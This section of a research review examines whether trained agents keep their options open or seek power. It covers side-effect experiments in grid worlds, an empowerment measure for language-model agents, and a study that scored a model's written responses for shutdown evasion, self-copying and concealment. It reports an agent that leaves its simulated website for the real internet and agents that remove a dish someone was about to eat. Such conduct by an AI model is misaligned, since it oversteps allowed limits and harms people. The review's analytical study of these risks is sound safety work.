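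The table shows how many side effects agents caused per episode in small grid worlds. Side effects include breaking a vase or pushing a box into a corner where it stays stuck. The sushi column shows how often the agent took away a dish that was moving along a conveyor belt towards a person about to eat it.

| Added reward | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
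| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents rewarded only for the task caused every side effect. Rewarding agents for being able to return to the start kept them from breaking a vase, but this failed when the task required an irreversible action. Once an agent could no longer return, further irreversible actions didn't reduce its reward, so it took the fastest path.

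The reward for future tasks prevented all the damage but gave the agent a reason to take the sushi, since a dish that someone has eaten can't feature in a later task. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by adding a baseline, so that the agent earns credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would still have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. These results come from exact calculations. When a neural network estimated the future values, the agent still caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase and 0.53 with the two boxes.

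Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make a similar change to benefit other agents. They add a reward for what others can expect to achieve afterwards, weighted by a coefficient. In one example, an agent carries a tool around long after it has finished with it, so nobody else can use it. If the coefficient is zero, the agent ignores its effect on others.

The evidence that agents don't automatically keep their options open is weaker than it looks, because each agent in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments learned one task in one environment, and the damaging path was shorter. An agent that maximises reward should take the shorter path, whatever it would do if both paths earned the same reward. The results show that ordinary reward doesn't lead agents to keep their options open when doing so lowers their reward. The experiments didn't test what an agent trained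 on many tasks would do when it could keep its options open without losing reward.

### Influence in language-model agents

Language models have learned from a much wider range of material than any grid-world agent, and developers now use them as agents that browse websites and call software tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure how much such agents influence what happens next. They gave existing models goals and recorded what the models did, without training them or rewarding them for control.

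Their measure, effective empowerment, is the information that the agent's action carries about a later state:

I(a; s* | s) = E[log P(s* | s, a) − log P(s* | s)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s* is the state after a random number of further steps, with fewer steps being more likely. The average covers the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Original empowerment uses the best possible mix of actions instead, so an agent that always steps right still has 2.32 bits in the centre of the 25-cell room. Its effective empowerment there is zero, because its action is always the same and knowing it doesn't improve our prediction of s*.

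Text makes the calculation difficult, since a website or a game can describe the same state in many ways. The method, EELMA, first turns each observation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns one score for how well a later observation fits the current one, and a second that also takes the action into account. Training raises the scores of observations that did follow and lowers those of observations from other recordings. The estimate is the difference between the two scores, averaged over the data.

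Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values by counting. EELMA's estimates ranked states in a similar order to the true values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations in the grid world, counting had an average error of 0.30 bits because it treated each wording as a new state, while EELMA's average error was 0.05 bits.

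In these games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the prompt's instructions to reason before acting cut effective empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

The results on realistic tasks were mixed. The web tests ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The tool tests ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

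| Setting | Relation between effective empowerment and reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Strong, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | Flat |
| WebArena: all four sites together | Weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Both rose with model size |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed, with smaller models scoring higher on empowerment |

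High empowerment did not always come with success. Shopping tasks often depend on comparing prices, so an agent can move around the site freely and still give the wrong answer. On the retail tasks, where all the models succeeded less than 8% of the time, the smaller ones invented tool calls and got back many different error messages, so their actions did affect what they saw next. On Reddit, one model left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its task.

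Still, effective empowerment tracked reward better than measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. Across the τ-bench results, its rank correlation with reward was 0.71, compared with −0.71 for the entropy of the states visited. More capable models made fewer distinct tool calls, so measures of variety ranked them lower.

Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exercises while pursuing its goals, so none of these results show that the models prefer to have options. An irreversible choice can score very highly. Suppose an agent at a fork takes each of two one-way doors half the time, depending on its goal. Its choice carries 1 bit of information about where it will be at any later time. If the doors opened both ways and the agent later wandered between the two sides, its choice would carry less and less information about where it would be in the distant future. Effective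 empowerment at the fork would therefore be higher with one-way doors, even though going through one closes off half the agent's options.

One test looked more like a search for power. The researchers removed the automatic login from the shop administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value comes from estimation error. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in, but the agent couldn't do its task without it. The method may help spot when an agent gains access to something important, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have sought that access without needing it.

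### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through three stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example responses (supervised training), then learned from pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it when an automatic checker accepted its answer, for example in mathematics or coding. This last stage is close to ordinary multitask reward, though it followed the two earlier stages.

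The researchers gave 16 saved versions of the model 76 prompts covering six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted actions. A second language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5. As a check, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses.

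| Stage | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell well below where it started. Most of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. From the start of reinforcement learning until step 450, the rate moved between 34% and 46% with no clear direction, and its peak at step 200 was only six responses above the rate after preference training. The judges also disagreed most at step 200. Two judges who each flagged 46% of responses at random would agree about half the time, so their 55% agreement is not much better than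 chance.

The later decline is more convincing. Between supervised training and the final version, 13 prompts stopped producing a flagged response and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. For two tests of the drop in scores, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02, but this discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion much. The figure for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% at the end.

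Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, which fits the earlier point that what training reinforces depends on its tasks. The model may instead have become less likely to express such reasoning without any change in what it would do. The experiment also capped the length of responses, so if later versions reasoned for longer, the cap could have cut off more of their responses before a plan appeared.

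The study measures what a model writes about imagined situations. Some prompts practically invite the behaviour. One asks how the model would deal with climate sceptics who plan to attend a conference, and whether it would consider subtle methods that people might not notice. A model could describe such a method and never use it, or keep its options open in a real environment without mentioning the idea. The falling rate is therefore evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more talk of self-preservation and deception, but only indirect evidence about whether models keep their options open.

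### What each experiment rewarded and measured

| Work | What training rewarded | What the researchers measured | What it is mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Each candidate reward in turn | Fitness over many environments | Which rewards are useful |
| *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* | A reward learned over many lifetimes | What the learned reward encourages | Which rewards are useful |
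| Norman and Clune | Total task reward over several episodes | Reward and amount of exploration | Ability to explore |
| Stooke and colleagues | Meeting a given goal, with some changes to the objective | Scores, behaviour in special tests, internal activity | Mostly ability |
| Krakovna and colleagues | One task, with or without a reward for future tasks | Side effects and interference | The effect of the added reward |
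| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | One agent's task plus what others could achieve | Behaviour at different coefficients | The effect of the added reward |
| Song and colleagues | No new training | Influence of actions on later states | Ability |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Answers that a checker accepts | Reasoning in written responses | What the model expresses |

XLand comes closest to testing a disposition, because some of its tests left the agent with a choice that its goal didn't settle.

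### Choices the task left open

In one XLand test, the agent could meet its goal by placing either of two spheres on a certain floor. The spheres were equally far from that floor, but another player needed one of them on a different floor. Stooke and colleagues compared 13 versions of the agent saved during its last stage of training, running each pairing in 1,000 worlds. When an agent played against a copy of itself, later versions more often chose the sphere that the other player didn't need, though average reward on the task didn't necessarily increase.

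Ordinary rewards had apparently produced a tendency to avoid conflict that carried over to a new situation, as the last step of the argument about open positions requires. But the agent may simply have learned to stay out of other players' way because it often lost when it didn't. Early versions, which didn't avoid conflict, earned less reward the more training their opponents had. The tendency also concerns rivals and doesn't involve keeping more states within reach.

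Another test did involve an irreversible loss. Agents had to reach an object on the far side of a chasm, and the only way across was to build a ramp. They fell into the chasm, couldn't get out and never earned any reward. Training had included no such traps, and Stooke and colleagues infer that the agents act as if they can't get trapped.

Even after hundreds of thousands of games, these agents had evidently not learned a general caution about places they couldn't leave. A defender of the argument could fairly answer that they had no reason to learn it in training. Every region had a way out, and each agent knew its goal from the first step and kept it until the end of the episode. Under those conditions, an agent gains least from keeping its options open.

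A third test changed the goal partway through the episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well on the second goal as a version whose memory the researchers wiped when the goal changed, so it could evidently switch goals without trouble. But both versions apparently continued from whatever situation they were in at the switch, and the researchers counted only performance after it. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agent had kept other goals achievable while pursuing the first.

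A fairly small change would make this a test of whether the agent keeps its options open. The designers could add one-way drops to the training worlds and let goals change without warning in some games. They could then give the agent a goal that it knows will stay fixed, with two equally long routes to it, only one of which has a drop, and record how often it takes that route. Comparing it with a second agent, trained in the same worlds with goals that never change, would show how much of any tendency to avoid the drop came from training with unpredictable goals.
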